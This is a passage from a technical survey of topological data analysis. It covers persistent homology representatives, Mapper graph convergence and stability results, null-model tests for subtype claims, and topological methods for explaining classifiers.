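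The value 0.471 is also not the probability that this part of the brain explains the correlation with age. It comes from one person's data, and the analysts chose the noise level. Jittering the vertices leaves the tree's connections unchanged, so it doesn't test for vessels that the reconstruction algorithm might have missed or joined wrongly. Bendich, Marron and colleagues warn that such artefacts could affect their analysis of components.

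The Lipschitz bound is weak at this scale. With α = 0.1, it is about 4 times the straight-line distance over all 300,000 coordinates. If every coordinate moved by 0.001, that distance would be 0.55, and the bound would allow a change of 2.2 in a number that must lie between 0 and 1. The stability theorem for diagrams uses the largest single change instead, so it does not weaken as vertices are added.

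*Weighted persistence intensity regression* (Pegoraro and Beraha, 2026) estimates how the average diagram of the same arteries varies with age across the whole population. It measures distance from the root of each arterial tree instead of height. One region of the diagram corresponds to places where an artery turns back toward the root. Between the ages of 31 and 57, the estimated number of these turns per unit of artery length falls by 13.2%.

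Pegoraro and Beraha trace that region back to 18,861 vertices about 80 mm from the root, most of them ordinary points along a vessel rather than branches or tips. The sign and broad location of the result held when they left out each subject in turn or changed the settings. This is more useful to a biologist than one vertex in one brain, but it still does not identify a vessel. The scans are not anatomically aligned with each other, so the same position relative to the root may be a different artery in another person.

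### Loops and representative cycles

A loop is harder to locate than a component, because many different cycles of edges can go around the same hole. Dey, Hou and Mandal (2018) prove in *Persistent 1-Cycles* that the shortest cycle, an obvious choice, is NP-hard to find for loops with a finite lifetime. They also show that the shortest cycle is unstable.

Their example is a sphere with two holes. The rims of both holes enter first, then the surface between them, and finally a cone that closes the first hole. Once the surface is in place, the two rims count as the same loop, because one can slide along the surface to the other. The younger loop ends then, and the older one lasts until the cone closes it. The representative cycle must exist when the older loop appears, so it is whichever rim was complete first.

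Swapping the last vertex of one rim with the last vertex of the other is the smallest possible change in the order of entry, yet it moves the representative cycle from one rim to the other. If one rim had 10 edges and the other 1,000, the length of the cycle would change a hundredfold. No stability bound can therefore hold for optimal cycles, whether the analyst compares their positions or only their lengths. Dey, Hou and Mandal offer a faster algorithm that adds up short cycles, and show that its output is also unstable.

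*Harmonic persistent homology* (Basu and Cox, 2021) replaces the shortest cycle with a weighted average of the possible cycles. In one of its examples, every version of a loop uses the same two edges, then returns along either a direct edge or a two-edge detour. The shortest cycle takes the direct edge. The harmonic cycle gives the shared edges a weight of 1, the direct edge ⅔ and the detour ⅓.

They prove that, under technical conditions, these cycles change by at most a constant times the change in the function. For each bar, the theorem uses the harmonic cycle just before the loop ends. On the sphere with two holes, this removes the jump, because the surface is complete by then and both orders of entry give the same cycle. However, the location is less precise, because the cycle is spread over the surface instead of following one rim.

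*Tracking the Persistence of Harmonic Chains* (Hou, Parsa and Wang, 2024) also proves a stability theorem for harmonic cycles, but its set of bars differs from the one in the usual persistence diagram. So an analyst who has found an interesting point in an ordinary diagram cannot simply look up its location among these cycles.

### Persistence heatmaps

*Explainable Topological Data Analysis Using Persistence Heatmaps* (Bubenik, Wagner and Yadav, 2026) applies the averaging method to a classifier's output. The classifier computes the persistence diagram of a point cloud, converts the diagram to a vector and produces a score. The heatmap shows which parts of the cloud the score comes from.

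The method converts each diagram to a vector using a persistence landscape. Each diagram point (b, d) becomes a tent over the interval from b to d, with height (d − b)/2. At every position, the landscape records the height of the tallest tent, then the second tallest, and so on. The method also records which diagram point each height belongs to, so it can divide a linear classifier's score among the points. It then divides each point's share equally among the edges of its representative cycle, and each edge's share among the pixels it crosses, in proportion to length.

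Suppose a loop contributes 0.6 to the score and its cycle has 12 edges. Each edge receives 0.05, and a pixel containing 40% of one edge receives 0.02 from it. The pixel values add up to the score, much as SHAP values add up to the gap between an applicant's score and the reference score.

At this stage the heatmap is still unstable because the representative cycles can jump. Bubenik, Wagner and Yadav add Gaussian noise to the data many times and average the resulting heatmaps. The averaged pixels add up to the average score. Each averaged pixel has the same Lipschitz constant as before, 2M/(α√(2π)), where M is now the largest absolute value the pixel can take before averaging. The guarantee applies to each pixel separately, so the total change across a large heatmap can be much greater.

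In one test, the classifier had to distinguish a ring from the same ring with a smaller one attached. The researchers trained it on 100 clouds of 200 points for each kind and averaged over 10,000 noisy copies of a test cloud. The heatmap strongly highlighted the small ring, the only real difference between the classes. In another test, it marked the position of an anomaly in a time series, using only 50 noisy copies.

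These tests matter because a heatmap can be stable and sum to the correct total without being informative. Dividing the score equally among all pixels, for example, would satisfy both conditions but wouldn't locate anything. The synthetic examples provide some evidence of faithfulness because the researchers knew in advance where the difference was.

The guarantee also assumes a fixed method of computing the cycles. Different persistence algorithms can return different representative cycles for the same data, and averaging over noise in the data does not remove this dependence on the algorithm. An analyst can avoid it by using only the edge that starts each loop or the triangle that ends it, but this marks a single spot instead of the whole loop.

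## Convergence of Mapper graphs as data accumulate

Each node of a Mapper graph is a set of records, so the graph, unlike a persistence diagram, shows which records belong to each group. Singh, Mémoli and Carlsson introduced the method in 2007, and analysts have since used it to identify a subgroup of breast cancers and to classify the positions of basketball players. Its main guarantee is a theorem that, under suitable conditions, the graph converges to the Reeb graph as the data accumulate.

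### The Mapper algorithm

The algorithm has four steps:

1. Choose a filter function f, which gives every record a number. It could be an applicant's income or a model's output.
2. Cover the range of f with intervals of length r. Each interval overlaps the next by a fixed fraction g of that length.
3. For each interval, collect the records whose filter values lie in it and split them into clusters.
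4. Draw a node for each cluster, and an edge between any two clusters that share a record. Mathematicians call the result the nerve of the clusters.

Carrière, Michel and Oudot (2017), in *Statistical analysis and parameter selection for Mapper*, study a version of Mapper that links any two records at most δ apart. The clusters in an interval are the connected pieces of this network.

A small example uses 12 evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1, with height as the filter and δ = 0.6, which links each point only to its two neighbours. The intervals run from −1.1 to −0.3, from −0.6 to 0.6 and from 0.3 to 1.1. The lowest and highest intervals each contain five points, which form a single cluster. The middle interval contains three points on the left of the circle and three on the right, which form two clusters. Each of these two clusters shares one point with the bottom cluster and one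 with the top cluster, so the Mapper graph is a loop of four nodes.

If the overlaps shift up by 0.25, the lowest interval ends at −0.05, the middle one runs from −0.35 to 0.85, and the highest starts at 0.55. The overlaps no longer contain any data points, so the graph splits into four separate nodes. The data, δ and the size of the overlaps have not changed.

Mapper estimates the Reeb graph, which is defined using the whole shape X instead of a sample, and single values of f instead of intervals. For each value t, every connected piece of the set of points in X where f equals t becomes one point of the graph. On the circle, every height strictly between −1 and 1 gives two pieces and the extreme heights give one each, so the Reeb graph is a loop. A doughnut standing on its edge gives a loop with a stalk at the top and another at the bottom.

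### The approximation theorem

Carrière and colleagues compare the two graphs using extended persistence, which treats f as height. Ordinary persistence sweeps a graph from bottom to top and detects branches that point down, because each one starts a new component that later merges with an older one. It misses branches that point up, because no component appears or merges where such a branch splits off. Extended persistence adds a sweep from top to bottom, which detects them.

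The resulting diagram has one point for each trunk (whole connected component), downward branch, upward branch and loop in the graph. The point's coordinates are the lowest and highest filter values that the feature spans. The distance d between two graphs is the bottleneck distance between their diagrams, where a point can pair only with a point for the same type of feature or with the diagonal.

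Carrière and colleagues prove that

d(Reeb graph, Mapper graph) ≤ r + 2ω(δ).

Here ω is the modulus of continuity of f, so ω(δ) is the largest difference in f between two points of X that are at most δ apart. For height, or any other linear projection, ω(δ) is at most δ.

The shape X must be smooth and compact, every record must lie exactly on it, and the topology of the sets where f is constant may change at only finitely many values. There are three further conditions:

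- δ must be small compared with the bends and gaps in X, or links could cut across a gap. It can be at most a quarter of the reach (the distance from X within which every point has a single nearest point on X). It can also be at most a quarter of the convexity radius (the size up to which a ball within X contains the shortest paths between its points).
- Any two records within δ of each other must differ in f by less than gr, the length of an overlap. Otherwise a link can jump over an overlap without leaving a record in it. This happened on the circle, where neighbours differ in height by up to 0.5 and the overlaps are only 0.3 long.
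- δ must be at least four times the Hausdorff distance between the sample and X, so that the network has no breaks where X has none.

The proof uses the Vietoris–Rips complex at scale δ as an intermediate object, with f extended linearly across its edges and triangles. An earlier theorem by Dey and Wang bounds the distance between the Reeb graphs of this complex and of X by 2ω(δ). Grouping the points of the complex by intervals of f instead of single values changes the diagram by at most r. No edge crosses an entire overlap between intervals, so the Mapper graph of the complex is identical to the Mapper graph of the records alone.

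On the circle, 64 evenly spaced points satisfy every condition with δ = 0.2, r = 0.51 and g = 0.4, and the bound is 0.91. The loop in the Reeb graph spans heights from −1 to 1, so its point in the persistence diagram is at distance 1 from the diagonal, which exceeds the bound. The Mapper graph must therefore contain a loop, wherever the analyst places the intervals.

### The rate and the effect of dimension

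To get a convergence rate, Carrière and colleagues assume that the records are independent draws from a distribution without thin regions. Every ball of radius t around a point of X must have probability at least min(1, atᵇ). The exponent b is roughly the intrinsic dimension of the data, so it is 2 for data on a surface, however many columns the table has.

With n records, the gaps in the sample are then at most of order (log n / n)^(1/b). The paper sets

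δ = 8 · (2 log n / (an))^(1/b),

takes g between ⅓ and ½, and makes r just large enough to satisfy the second condition. If ω(x)/x never increases with x, the expected distance between the two graphs is of order

ω((log n / n)^(1/b)).

In the worst case over the same class of distributions, any estimator has an expected error at least of order ω((1/n)^(1/b)), so Mapper is optimal up to the logarithm. The proof compares two distributions. One has all its mass at a single point, and the other moves a share 1/n of that mass onto a segment of length (an)^(−1/b) starting at the point. With probability about 37%, all n draws from the second distribution miss the segment. The sample is then identical to one from the first distribution, although the two Reeb graphs differ by half of ω at the segment's length.

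For a filter with Lipschitz constant 1, and with all other constants set to one, the rate is (log n / n)^(1/b):

| Records | b = 2 | b = 5 | b = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.004 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.0004 | 0.05 | 0.21 |

If the filter runs from 0 to 1, an error of 0.33 is enough to remove any branch or loop that spans less than about two thirds of the range. Reducing the error to 0.004 in ten dimensions would take around 10²⁶ records.

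The real constants are less favourable. With a = 1 and g = 0.4, the paper's settings give a bound of 4.5δ. For a million records, this is 0.19 when b is 2 and more than 12 when b is 10. The bound for b = 10 is useless, because a = 1 implies that no two records are more than 1 apart.

An analyst rarely knows a or b, so Carrière and colleagues also give a way to choose the settings automatically. They draw a random subsample of slightly fewer than n/log n records (about 1,080 when n is 10,000), set δ to the Hausdorff distance between the subsample and the full data, and choose r as before. The convergence rate worsens only by logarithmic factors. This method replaces the common practice of trying a large grid of settings and keeping a range in which the graph looks stable, a practice that has no statistical guarantee.

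### Confidence regions for loops and branches

Confidence regions for Mapper graphs work as they do for ordinary persistence diagrams. A loop or branch is significant if the box around its point in the diagram does not touch the diagonal. Carrière and colleagues offer two ways to find the size of the box.

One method combines the approximation theorem with subsampling. It is valid for large samples if the analyst knows an upper bound on ω, but its boxes are very wide, even for 10 million points on a Klein bottle, a closed surface that can avoid crossing itself only in four or more dimensions.

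Alternatively, the analyst can use the bootstrap, rebuilding the Mapper graph from resampled records many times and measuring each rebuilt graph's distance from the original. In the paper's experiments, the box size is the distance that 15 of 100 rebuilt graphs exceed. These boxes are small enough to use, but Carrière and colleagues leave open whether the bootstrap is valid for Mapper graphs.

They tested it on several data sets. For 145 people in a diabetes study, the graph had two branches, matching two groups that earlier researchers had found, and both were significant at the 85% level. For 72 photographs of a duck taken from different angles, the graph contained the loop expected from a full rotation, but its box touched the diagonal. The test therefore missed a real loop, probably because there were so few images.

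A third data set, a noisy crater shape, violated the assumption that every record lies exactly on X. The researchers first removed the points with a large distance to a measure. The graph still had small loops and stray components, but none that looked like artefacts was significant.

### Different graphs with the same diagram

The approximation theorem limits errors in which features appear, but not in how they are arranged. Suppose a trunk rises from 0 to 10, and a branch leaves it at 3 and ends at 8. A loop from 5 to 7 could lie on the trunk or on the branch. The diagrams are identical either way, so the distance between the two graphs is zero. If the upper trunk and the branch were two groups of patients, the theorem would not determine which group contains the loop.

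Carrière and Oudot (2015), in *Structure and Stability of the 1-Dimensional Mapper*, call such a diagram a "bag-of-features" signature. They later proved that the ambiguity disappears for Reeb graphs that are close enough to each other, but an analyst with a single Mapper graph cannot check this condition.

Their 2015 paper determines exactly which features survive a given set of intervals, assuming the whole shape is known. It uses a variant of Mapper that draws a separate edge for every connected piece of an overlap. In this variant, a loop disappears exactly when its span fits inside one interval. The usual Mapper graph also loses some longer loops. For example, if two overlapping intervals cover a circle, each contains one arc, and the arcs overlap on the left and right. The variant keeps the loop by drawing two edges between the two nodes, but the usual graph merges these into one edge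 and loses the loop.

This analysis also shows which features are fragile. Changing f by at most ε moves each point of the diagram by at most ε. A loop that barely fails to fit inside an interval can therefore vanish after a tiny change in f, even if it is almost as long as the interval.

### Convergence in other distances

Other convergence theorems use distances that compare more than the inventory. *Probabilistic Convergence and Stability of Random Mapper Graphs* (Brown, Bobrowski and colleagues, 2019) uses the interleaving distance, which is based on maps from each graph into a slightly smoothed copy of the other. This distance is zero only when the graphs are the same, so it also depends on how their parts are arranged. The shape need not be smooth, and the data can be noisy if most of their density lies close to the shape. For a fixed set of intervals, the probability that the distance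 is at most the length of the longest interval tends to one as the sample grows. The theorem gives no rate, and the error shrinks further only if the analyst also shortens the intervals.

Carrière and Michel (2019), in *Statistical analysis of Mapper for stochastic and multivariate filters*, allow several filters at once, such as a classifier's estimated probabilities for each class. They define the distance between two points of a graph as the smallest range of filter values along a path between them, and compare the two graphs by the Gromov–Hausdorff distance. Their bound adds the errors from the size of the slices, the gaps in the sample and the estimation of the filters.

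The number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of filters. With ten intervals per filter, two filters need 100 boxes and ten filters need 10 billion, most of them empty. Carrière and Michel avoid this by building the slices from clusters of the filter values. For Lipschitz filters whose estimates converge quickly enough, the error is of order (p/n)^(2/((b+2)(b+4))), where p is the number of filters. They conjecture that this rate is not the best possible.

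In *Gromov-Wasserstein bound between Reeb and Mapper graphs*, Oulhaj, Carrière and Michel (2025) account for how many records each part of the graph contains. They treat each point of the Reeb graph as a set in the original space, weight the parts of both graphs by their share of the data, and measure the average distance the weight must travel to turn one graph into the other. This average distance is of order n^(−1/(2(d+α))), where d is the dimension of the shape and α is any positive number. The proof assumes that the clustering step finds the true connected pieces.

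An average distance suits claims about most of the data better than claims about rare groups. If a branch contained 1% of the records and the Mapper graph misplaced it, the average distance would rise by at most 1% of how far the branch was misplaced.

The table below gives the rates for a million records and Lipschitz filters, again with constants set to one. Because the methods use different distances, the figures show how strongly each rate depends on dimension but not which method is most accurate.

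| Result | What the distance compares | Assumptions about the data | 2 dimensions | 10 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carrière and colleagues | Inventory of branches and loops | Smooth shape, no noise | 0.004 | 0.33 |
| Brown and colleagues | Whole graph, up to smoothing | Density concentrated near the shape | No rate | No rate |
| Carrière and Michel, two filters | Filter ranges along paths | Smooth shape, no noise | 0.34 | 0.86 |
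| Oulhaj and colleagues | Sets of records, weighted by size | Smooth shape, bounded density | 0.03 | 0.50 |

### Stable paths in a single graph

Arendt, Broussard and colleagues (2025), in *Steinhaus Filtration and Stable Paths in the Mapper*, measure how well the data support each edge of a single Mapper graph, but prove no convergence result. An edge's weight is the Steinhaus distance between its two clusters, which is 1 minus the number of records they share divided by the number in at least one of them. If two 100-record clusters share one record, the weight is 1 − 1/199, or about 0.995. If they share 40, it is 1 − 40/160 = 0.75.

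The most stable path between two nodes is the one whose heaviest edge is as light as possible. It can be much longer than the shortest path. In one of the paper's examples, a single record creates a direct edge between two clusters, and without that record the shortest path has six edges.

The stability theorem applies to the persistence diagram produced by adding edges and higher-dimensional pieces in order of weight. If no weight changes by more than ε, the diagram moves by at most ε. The heaviest weight on the most stable path also changes by at most ε, but a tiny change in the weights can switch the path to a completely different route, just as it can change where a long-lived component starts.

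Arendt and colleagues used these paths to explain a classifier of clothing images with 93% accuracy. The most stable path between a node of mostly sneakers and a node of mostly ankle boots passed through clusters of gradually taller shoes, and the two classes looked alike near the middle. This is evidence about how the classifier's predictions overlap, but it depends on one set of intervals (40 along each of two filters) and one clustering method, and changing either could change many weights at once.

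### One sample and one filter

Convergence describes what happens as the sample grows, but an analyst has only one sample. The approximation theorem bounds the error for a finite sample, but two of its conditions involve the unknown shape, so the analyst cannot verify them from the data alone. If a thin bridge between two groups contained one in a million of the population, a sample of 10,000 records would miss it 99% of the time. The Mapper graph would probably have two pieces where the Reeb graph has one, and subsampling the same records would not reveal the error.

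The guarantee does not cover the choice of filter. If the filter on the circle is the distance from the centre instead of the height, every point has the same value, so the Reeb graph is a single point. Once the sample is dense enough, the Mapper graph matches it perfectly and has no loop. The graphs from the two filters are both correct for their filters, just as both SHAP calculations for the refused applicant were correct for their reference applicants.

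When the filter is a trained model's output, retraining changes the Reeb graph that Mapper estimates. The Mapper graphs of the same shape under two filters differ by at most r plus the largest difference between the filters. The two bank models that fitted past records equally well gave the refused applicant 98 and 68 points, so the bound is more than 30 points when that applicant is in the data. It therefore cannot guarantee that a branch or loop spanning less than 60 points would remain after retraining.

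## Mapper graphs under test, on ordinary data and on neural networks

The convergence theorem for Mapper applies to dense samples from a smooth shape, and analysts can rarely confirm that their data meet its conditions. Researchers have therefore measured how Mapper graphs change when they resample the data, change the settings, or replace the data with artificial records that contain no groups. Some settings give nearly the same graph for every sample, but that graph can still be wrong. The same problem arises when analysts use Mapper to explain neural networks.

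### Instability under resampling

Belchí, Brodzki and colleagues (2020), in *A Numerical Measure of the Instability of Mapper-Type Algorithms*, define instability as the expected distance between the Mapper graphs of two independent samples of the same size. The distance depends on which clusters each record belongs to. A record in an overlap has two cluster labels, one for each interval. The distance between two graphs is the share of records whose labels differ, after matching the labels within each interval as well as possible:

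D(f, g) = min_π (1/n) · #{ j : f(xⱼ) ≠ π(g(xⱼ)) }.

Here f(x) and g(x) are the sets of labels that the two graphs give to record x, and π runs over all ways of renaming the clusters within each interval. If 3 records out of 100 switch clusters, the distance is 0.03. Unlike the bottleneck distance, which ignores how many records a branch contains, this distance gives large clusters more influence than stray nodes. It counts a record with two changed labels the same as a record with one.

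An analyst with a single data set can estimate instability by splitting the records into k equal parts and building k graphs, each leaving out one part. The estimate is the average distance between all pairs of graphs, measured on the records each pair shares. With 1,000 records and k = 10, each graph uses 900 records and each pair shares 800.

Belchí and colleagues prove that, for a fixed set of bins (the slices of data that Mapper clusters), Mapper's instability tends to zero as the sample grows. The data need not lie on a smooth shape, but the bins must be bounded and convex, and the borders between clusters must have probability zero. In each bin, the clustering method must also have a single best solution and converge to it as the sample grows. The theorem does not give a rate of convergence or imply that the limiting graph is correct.

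The condition of a single best solution can fail on simple data. In one experiment, the researchers drew 3,600 points uniformly from a square, divided it into smaller squares, and had the clustering method split the points in each one into two clusters. A horizontal split is as good as a vertical one, so small differences between samples can determine the direction. Instability rose as they increased the number of squares from 1 to 36.

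To choose settings, Belchí and colleagues look for local minima of instability. The overall minimum would be no help, because a single interval with a single cluster has an instability of zero for any data. They tested the idea on 5,000 noisy points from two concentric circles, varying the distance at which Mapper links two points:

| Link distance | Instability | Mapper graph |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06 to 0.09 | Falls | Both circles, with fewer stray pieces |
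| Just above 0.1 | Spikes | The inner circle loses detail |
| About 0.32 | Spikes | The inner circle disappears |
| About 0.45 | Rises sharply | The circles begin to merge |
| 0.53 to 0.58 | Settles | Two loops joined together |

Instability is high where the graph changes from one structure to another, so it helps locate those transitions. But in the last stable range, the graph joins two circles that are separate in the data. Belchí and colleagues advise examining instability over the whole range of settings. They suggest that extra structure is more likely to be real if it appears with little increase in instability.

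### Stable graphs with false loops

Sen, Singh and Tiwari (2026), in *A Three Axis Evaluation Framework for Mapper Algorithms*, tested several versions of Mapper on about 2,100 points sampled from a "Swiss roll", a flat sheet with a rectangular hole, rolled into a spiral. With height along the roll as the filter, the Reeb graph has exactly one loop, which goes around the hole.

They compared conventional Mapper with two variants. F-Mapper replaces the equal intervals with fuzzy groups, so a filter value can belong partly to several groups. Ball Mapper, which has no filter, covers the data with balls of a fixed radius, draws a node for each ball, and joins two nodes if their balls share a data point.

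Across 50 bootstrap samples, the standard deviation of the number of loops was 8.8% of the mean for Ball Mapper, 14.9% for conventional Mapper and 37.1% for F-Mapper. Ball Mapper was the most stable by this measure, but it produced hundreds of loops. In a related test with different noise levels and radii, the number ranged from 339 to 482.

Expressing the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean also favours methods that find many loops. F-Mapper found 3.6 loops on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.3 loops. For a method that finds 400 loops, a standard deviation of 8.8% is about 35 loops.

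Most of Ball Mapper's loops come from overlaps between its balls. Sen and colleagues count loops as edges minus nodes plus connected pieces. If five balls share one data point, they form 5 nodes joined by 10 edges, and this formula gives 6 loops even though there is no hole. A full topological calculation would fill in the triangles between mutually overlapping balls and remove these loops.

Ball Mapper has a stability theorem, which Sen and colleagues cite from earlier work. If two point clouds are within Hausdorff distance δ of each other, the theorem relates features at radius ε in one to features at radius 3ε + 2δ in the other. It applies to the complex with its triangles filled in, so it does not cover the loop counts in this experiment. It also does not guarantee anything about features that disappear when the radius triples.

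Conventional Mapper found the right number of loops with few intervals but not with many:

| Intervals | Loops, conventional Mapper | Loops, F-Mapper |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 1 |
| 12 | 1 | 3 |
| 24 | 26 | 11 |
| 28 | 28 | 6 |
| 32 | 26 | 4 |
| 40 | 18 | 2 |

F-Mapper produces fewer false loops partly because it splits the sheet into pieces. Its graph had 39 separate pieces at 28 intervals, although the sheet is connected.

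Combining many graphs did not solve the problem either. Sen and colleagues tested Ensemble Mapper, which selects ten good clusterings from a range of settings and merges them. It kept the Swiss roll in one piece, while conventional Mapper split it into as many as nine. But the merged graph had about 27 loops, and the one for a noisy circle had more than 40. In another test, the setting with the best stability score (12 intervals with 70% overlap) preserved neither the topology nor the shape of the roll.

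The sample is too sparse to meet the conditions of the approximation theorem of Carrière and colleagues, so none of this contradicts the theorem. Neighbouring layers of the roll are about 6.3 units apart, so the reach is at most 3.1 and the link distance can be at most 0.8. The link distance must also be at least four times the Hausdorff distance between the sample and the sheet, so every point on the sheet would have to be within 0.2 units of a data point. Discs of that radius around 2,100 data points have a total area of about 260 square units, while the sheet measures about 89 by 21 units, or nearly 1,900 square units before the hole is cut.

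### Communities without subtypes

Researchers often interpret groups of closely connected nodes in a Mapper graph as subtypes of patients, voters or players. *A Null Model for Assessing Mapper-Based Subtype Claims* (Topaz, 2026) shows that such groups can differ even when the data come from a single population.

Suppose income and balance rise together among a bank's applicants, and the data form one smooth, elongated cloud. A filter along the cloud's longest direction sorts the applicants from poorer to richer. The groups at the two ends then have different average incomes, although there are no distinct types of applicant.

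Topaz proves this for normally distributed data with mean zero, sliced into intervals along the direction of greatest variance. If u is the unit vector in that direction and f is the filter, the average of feature j at filter value c is

E[Xⱼ | f = c] = uⱼ · c.

The average of every feature with nonzero uⱼ therefore changes steadily along the filter. The theorem covers plain intervals, but real Mapper graphs also depend on clustering, so Topaz tests the full procedure by simulation.

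The test divides the graph into communities, which are groups of densely connected nodes, and splits the features into two blocks. For each community, it averages the features in each block. The test statistic is the largest difference between any two communities' averages in either block. Topaz draws 200 artificial data sets from a single normal distribution with the same covariances as the real data and runs the same Mapper procedure on each. The p-value is approximately the share of artificial data sets whose statistic is at least as large as that of the real data.

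With enough data, the simpler test of shuffling the records among the communities gives a significant result whether or not there are subtypes. This is because differences between shuffled groups shrink in proportion to 1/√n, while differences between slices along a filter do not.

Topaz applied the new test to approximate reconstructions of four published analyses:

| Data | Records | p-value, all communities | p-value without single-member communities |
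|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, gene expression | 336 | 0.24 | No such communities |
| Breast cancer, with survival as a second filter | 336 | 0.10 | No such communities |
| Votes in the US House | 438 | 0.95 | No such communities |
| Basketball players | 452 | Below 0.005 | 1.00 |
| Brain tumours (lower-grade glioma) | 534 | Below 0.01 | 0.20 |

The basketball result depends on a few unusual players. Of the graph's 40 communities, 26 contain a single player. Because the statistic is the largest difference between any two communities, one player with extreme numbers can determine it. Leaving out the single-player communities reduces it from 5.34 to 1.80, which moves it from 5.51 standard deviations above the average for the artificial data to 2.31 below. The same reversal occurred in all 20 combinations of settings that Topaz tried. Topaz had not planned this exclusion in advance and describes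 it as a sensitivity check.

In the breast cancer data, the largest difference between communities was 0.159, compared with an average of 0.136 and a standard deviation of 0.173 in the artificial data sets. The original study interpreted the communities as clinically meaningful subtypes, including one with high survival. Under the shuffling test, the communities look highly significant, at 4.4 standard deviations above the average.

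A high p-value does not rule out subtypes. House members belong to two parties, yet the voting data have a p-value of 0.95. The communities in the voting data match the parties closely, but a smooth artificial cloud with the same covariances produces communities that differ even more at its extremes.

Simulations confirm that the test rarely detects real groups. Topaz generated 200 data sets from two populations whose averages differed by 2 in every feature, and the test never rejected the single-population model. The gap between the populations increases the covariances, which the artificial data then reproduce.

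The test also makes the opposite error, rejecting the null hypothesis in 79.5% of data sets drawn from a single population with heavy tails (frequent extreme values). A low p-value is therefore weak evidence of subtypes when the data are far from normal. For the breast cancer data, the test shows that differences between Mapper communities are not enough to establish subtypes without other evidence. Topaz surveyed ten published Mapper studies and found only one that compared its graph's structure with any model of data without groups.

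### Explaining a text classifier

In *Topological Interpretability for Deep-Learning*, Spannaus, Hanson and colleagues (2023) use Mapper to find words that a neural network associates with each class. Their main example is a network that reads cancer pathology reports and identifies, among other things, where the cancer started. They build a Mapper graph from the network's internal representations of the reports, with filters that include the network's predicted probabilities and each report's true label.

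For each type of cancer, they select the nodes where the network is more than 97% accurate. The network represents words as points in space, and they score each word in those nodes' reports by its distance to a measure, which here is the average squared distance from the word to its nearest neighbours among all words in reports with the same label. A low score means that the word lies in a dense region of that label's vocabulary.

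To measure stability, they took 500 test documents from each of two data sets and compared each document with nearby ones in the same class. They divided the change in the explanation by the change in the input and reported the largest ratio:

| Data | Mapper-based method | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathology reports | 0.0013 | 0.570 | 0.02 |
| Newsgroup messages | 0.246 | 0.561 | 0.902 |

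The Mapper-based method has the lowest ratio on both data sets. But these ratios were measured on a sample, so they do not bound the ratio for pairs of documents outside it. They also depend on the scale of each method's scores. Dividing all of a method's scores by ten would divide its ratio by ten without changing the ranking of words. The formula does not correct for the different scales of the three methods.

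The method's design also makes its scores stable, because a word's score comes from all the documents in a class and barely depends on the particular document. The software that gives every applicant the same reason for a refusal is a more extreme case of this.

The explanations are much less stable when the analyst changes m, the share of words that count as neighbours. With m = 0.05, the top ten words for a newsgroup about atheism were mostly fragments of frequent posters' email addresses. With m = 0.1, all ten were different, starting with "unwilling", "hatred" and "victims". The second list is easier to interpret, but a classifier could well have used the addresses, since they identify people who post to that group.

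The word lists also provide little evidence of faithfulness. The top five words for breast cancer are "absent", "htn" (hypertension), "individual", "obvious" and "marked". All five are also among the top 25 for prostate cancer, so they cannot explain why the network chose one diagnosis over the other. A direct test would be to remove the top words from a report and check whether the prediction changes.

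Spannaus and colleagues set the number of intervals and the overlap using the guidelines of Carrière and colleagues, but this does not guarantee that their graph converges. The convergence theorem covers a single continuous filter on a smooth shape. A class label is not continuous, and the researchers did not test whether the representations lie on a smooth shape or estimate its dimension.

Dimension matters because the method reduces each representation to 100 coordinates before building the graph. With all constants set to one, the convergence rate for the roughly 236,000 training reports gives an error of 0.37 if the data have ten intrinsic dimensions and 0.91 if they have a hundred. The filter runs from 0 to 1, so an error of 0.91 would rule out almost nothing.

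Using the true label as a filter keeps reports with different labels in different nodes, so the separation between breast and prostate cancer in the graph is not evidence that the network separates them.

### Comparing sets of explanations

LIME and SHAP produce numbers on different scales, which makes them hard to compare directly. *Topological Representations of Local Explanations* (Xenopoulos, Nonato and colleagues, 2022) compares the shapes of their outputs instead. Its method, GALE, treats the attributions for each record as a point and builds a Mapper graph of these points, with the model's predicted probability as the filter. GALE then computes the graph's extended persistence diagram and measures the distance between two explanation methods as the bottleneck distance between their diagrams.

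GALE chooses the Mapper settings by grid search. For each combination of settings, it resamples the explanations 100 times and records how far the diagram moves and how many pieces the graph has. It favors settings that produce small movements and few pieces.

The researchers checked stability by running LIME 30 times on each of eight data sets. On a diabetes data set, the average distance between two runs, on a probability scale from 0 to 1, was about 0.013 with the chosen settings and 0.093 with fixed ones. The average number of pieces fell from 36.4 to 4.3. The largest average distance with the chosen settings was about 0.065, on a synthetic data set of circles. The fixed settings gave more stable diagrams on two synthetic data sets.

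These measurements concern the overall shape of the explanations, which can stay the same while individual explanations change. Suppose one method gives a refused applicant −43 for income and −13 for balance, and another method swaps the income and balance values for every applicant. The distances between applicants' explanations are the same under both methods, and so are the predicted probabilities. The Mapper graphs are therefore identical and GALE gives a distance of zero, although the methods disagree about the main reason for the refusal.

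This limits what the comparison of LIME and SHAP can show. Xenopoulos and colleagues found distances of 0.01 or less between the two methods on all seven real data sets, including German credit. Distances this small mean the two sets of explanations have similar branches and loops, but the methods may still rank the features differently.

A large difference can be more informative. In one experiment, a record belonged to class 1 exactly when at least one of its features was zero. The researchers applied three attribution methods with five reference inputs each. An all-zero reference should give misleading attributions because it treats zero, the value that determines the class, as neutral. Across 20 such data sets, the three combinations that used this reference were clearly farther from the rest.

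For exact SHAP values, one condition of the convergence theorem does hold. The attributions e₁, …, e_d add up to the prediction minus a fixed reference value, so the filter is the sum of the coordinates plus a constant. For two records with attributions e and e′,

|f(e) − f(e′)| = |Σᵢ (eᵢ − e′ᵢ)| ≤ √d · ‖e − e′‖,

and the filter is Lipschitz with constant √d.

LIME coefficients have no such property. In the bank's model, all applicants far from the penalty threshold have coefficients close to 2 and 1, but their scores can differ by dozens of points. Nearly identical explanations can therefore have very different filter values, so the prediction is not a continuous function of the explanation and the theorem does not apply. The other conditions, such as a smooth shape and a dense enough sample, remain unchecked for both methods.

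### Following data through the layers

In Paluzo-Hidalgo's stability theorem for simple neural networks, the analyst chooses the overlapping sets only at the output layer. For each earlier layer, the method finds all the activations that the network sends into a given output set and splits them into connected pieces. Each layer has its own complex, with a node for each piece and edges between pieces that overlap.

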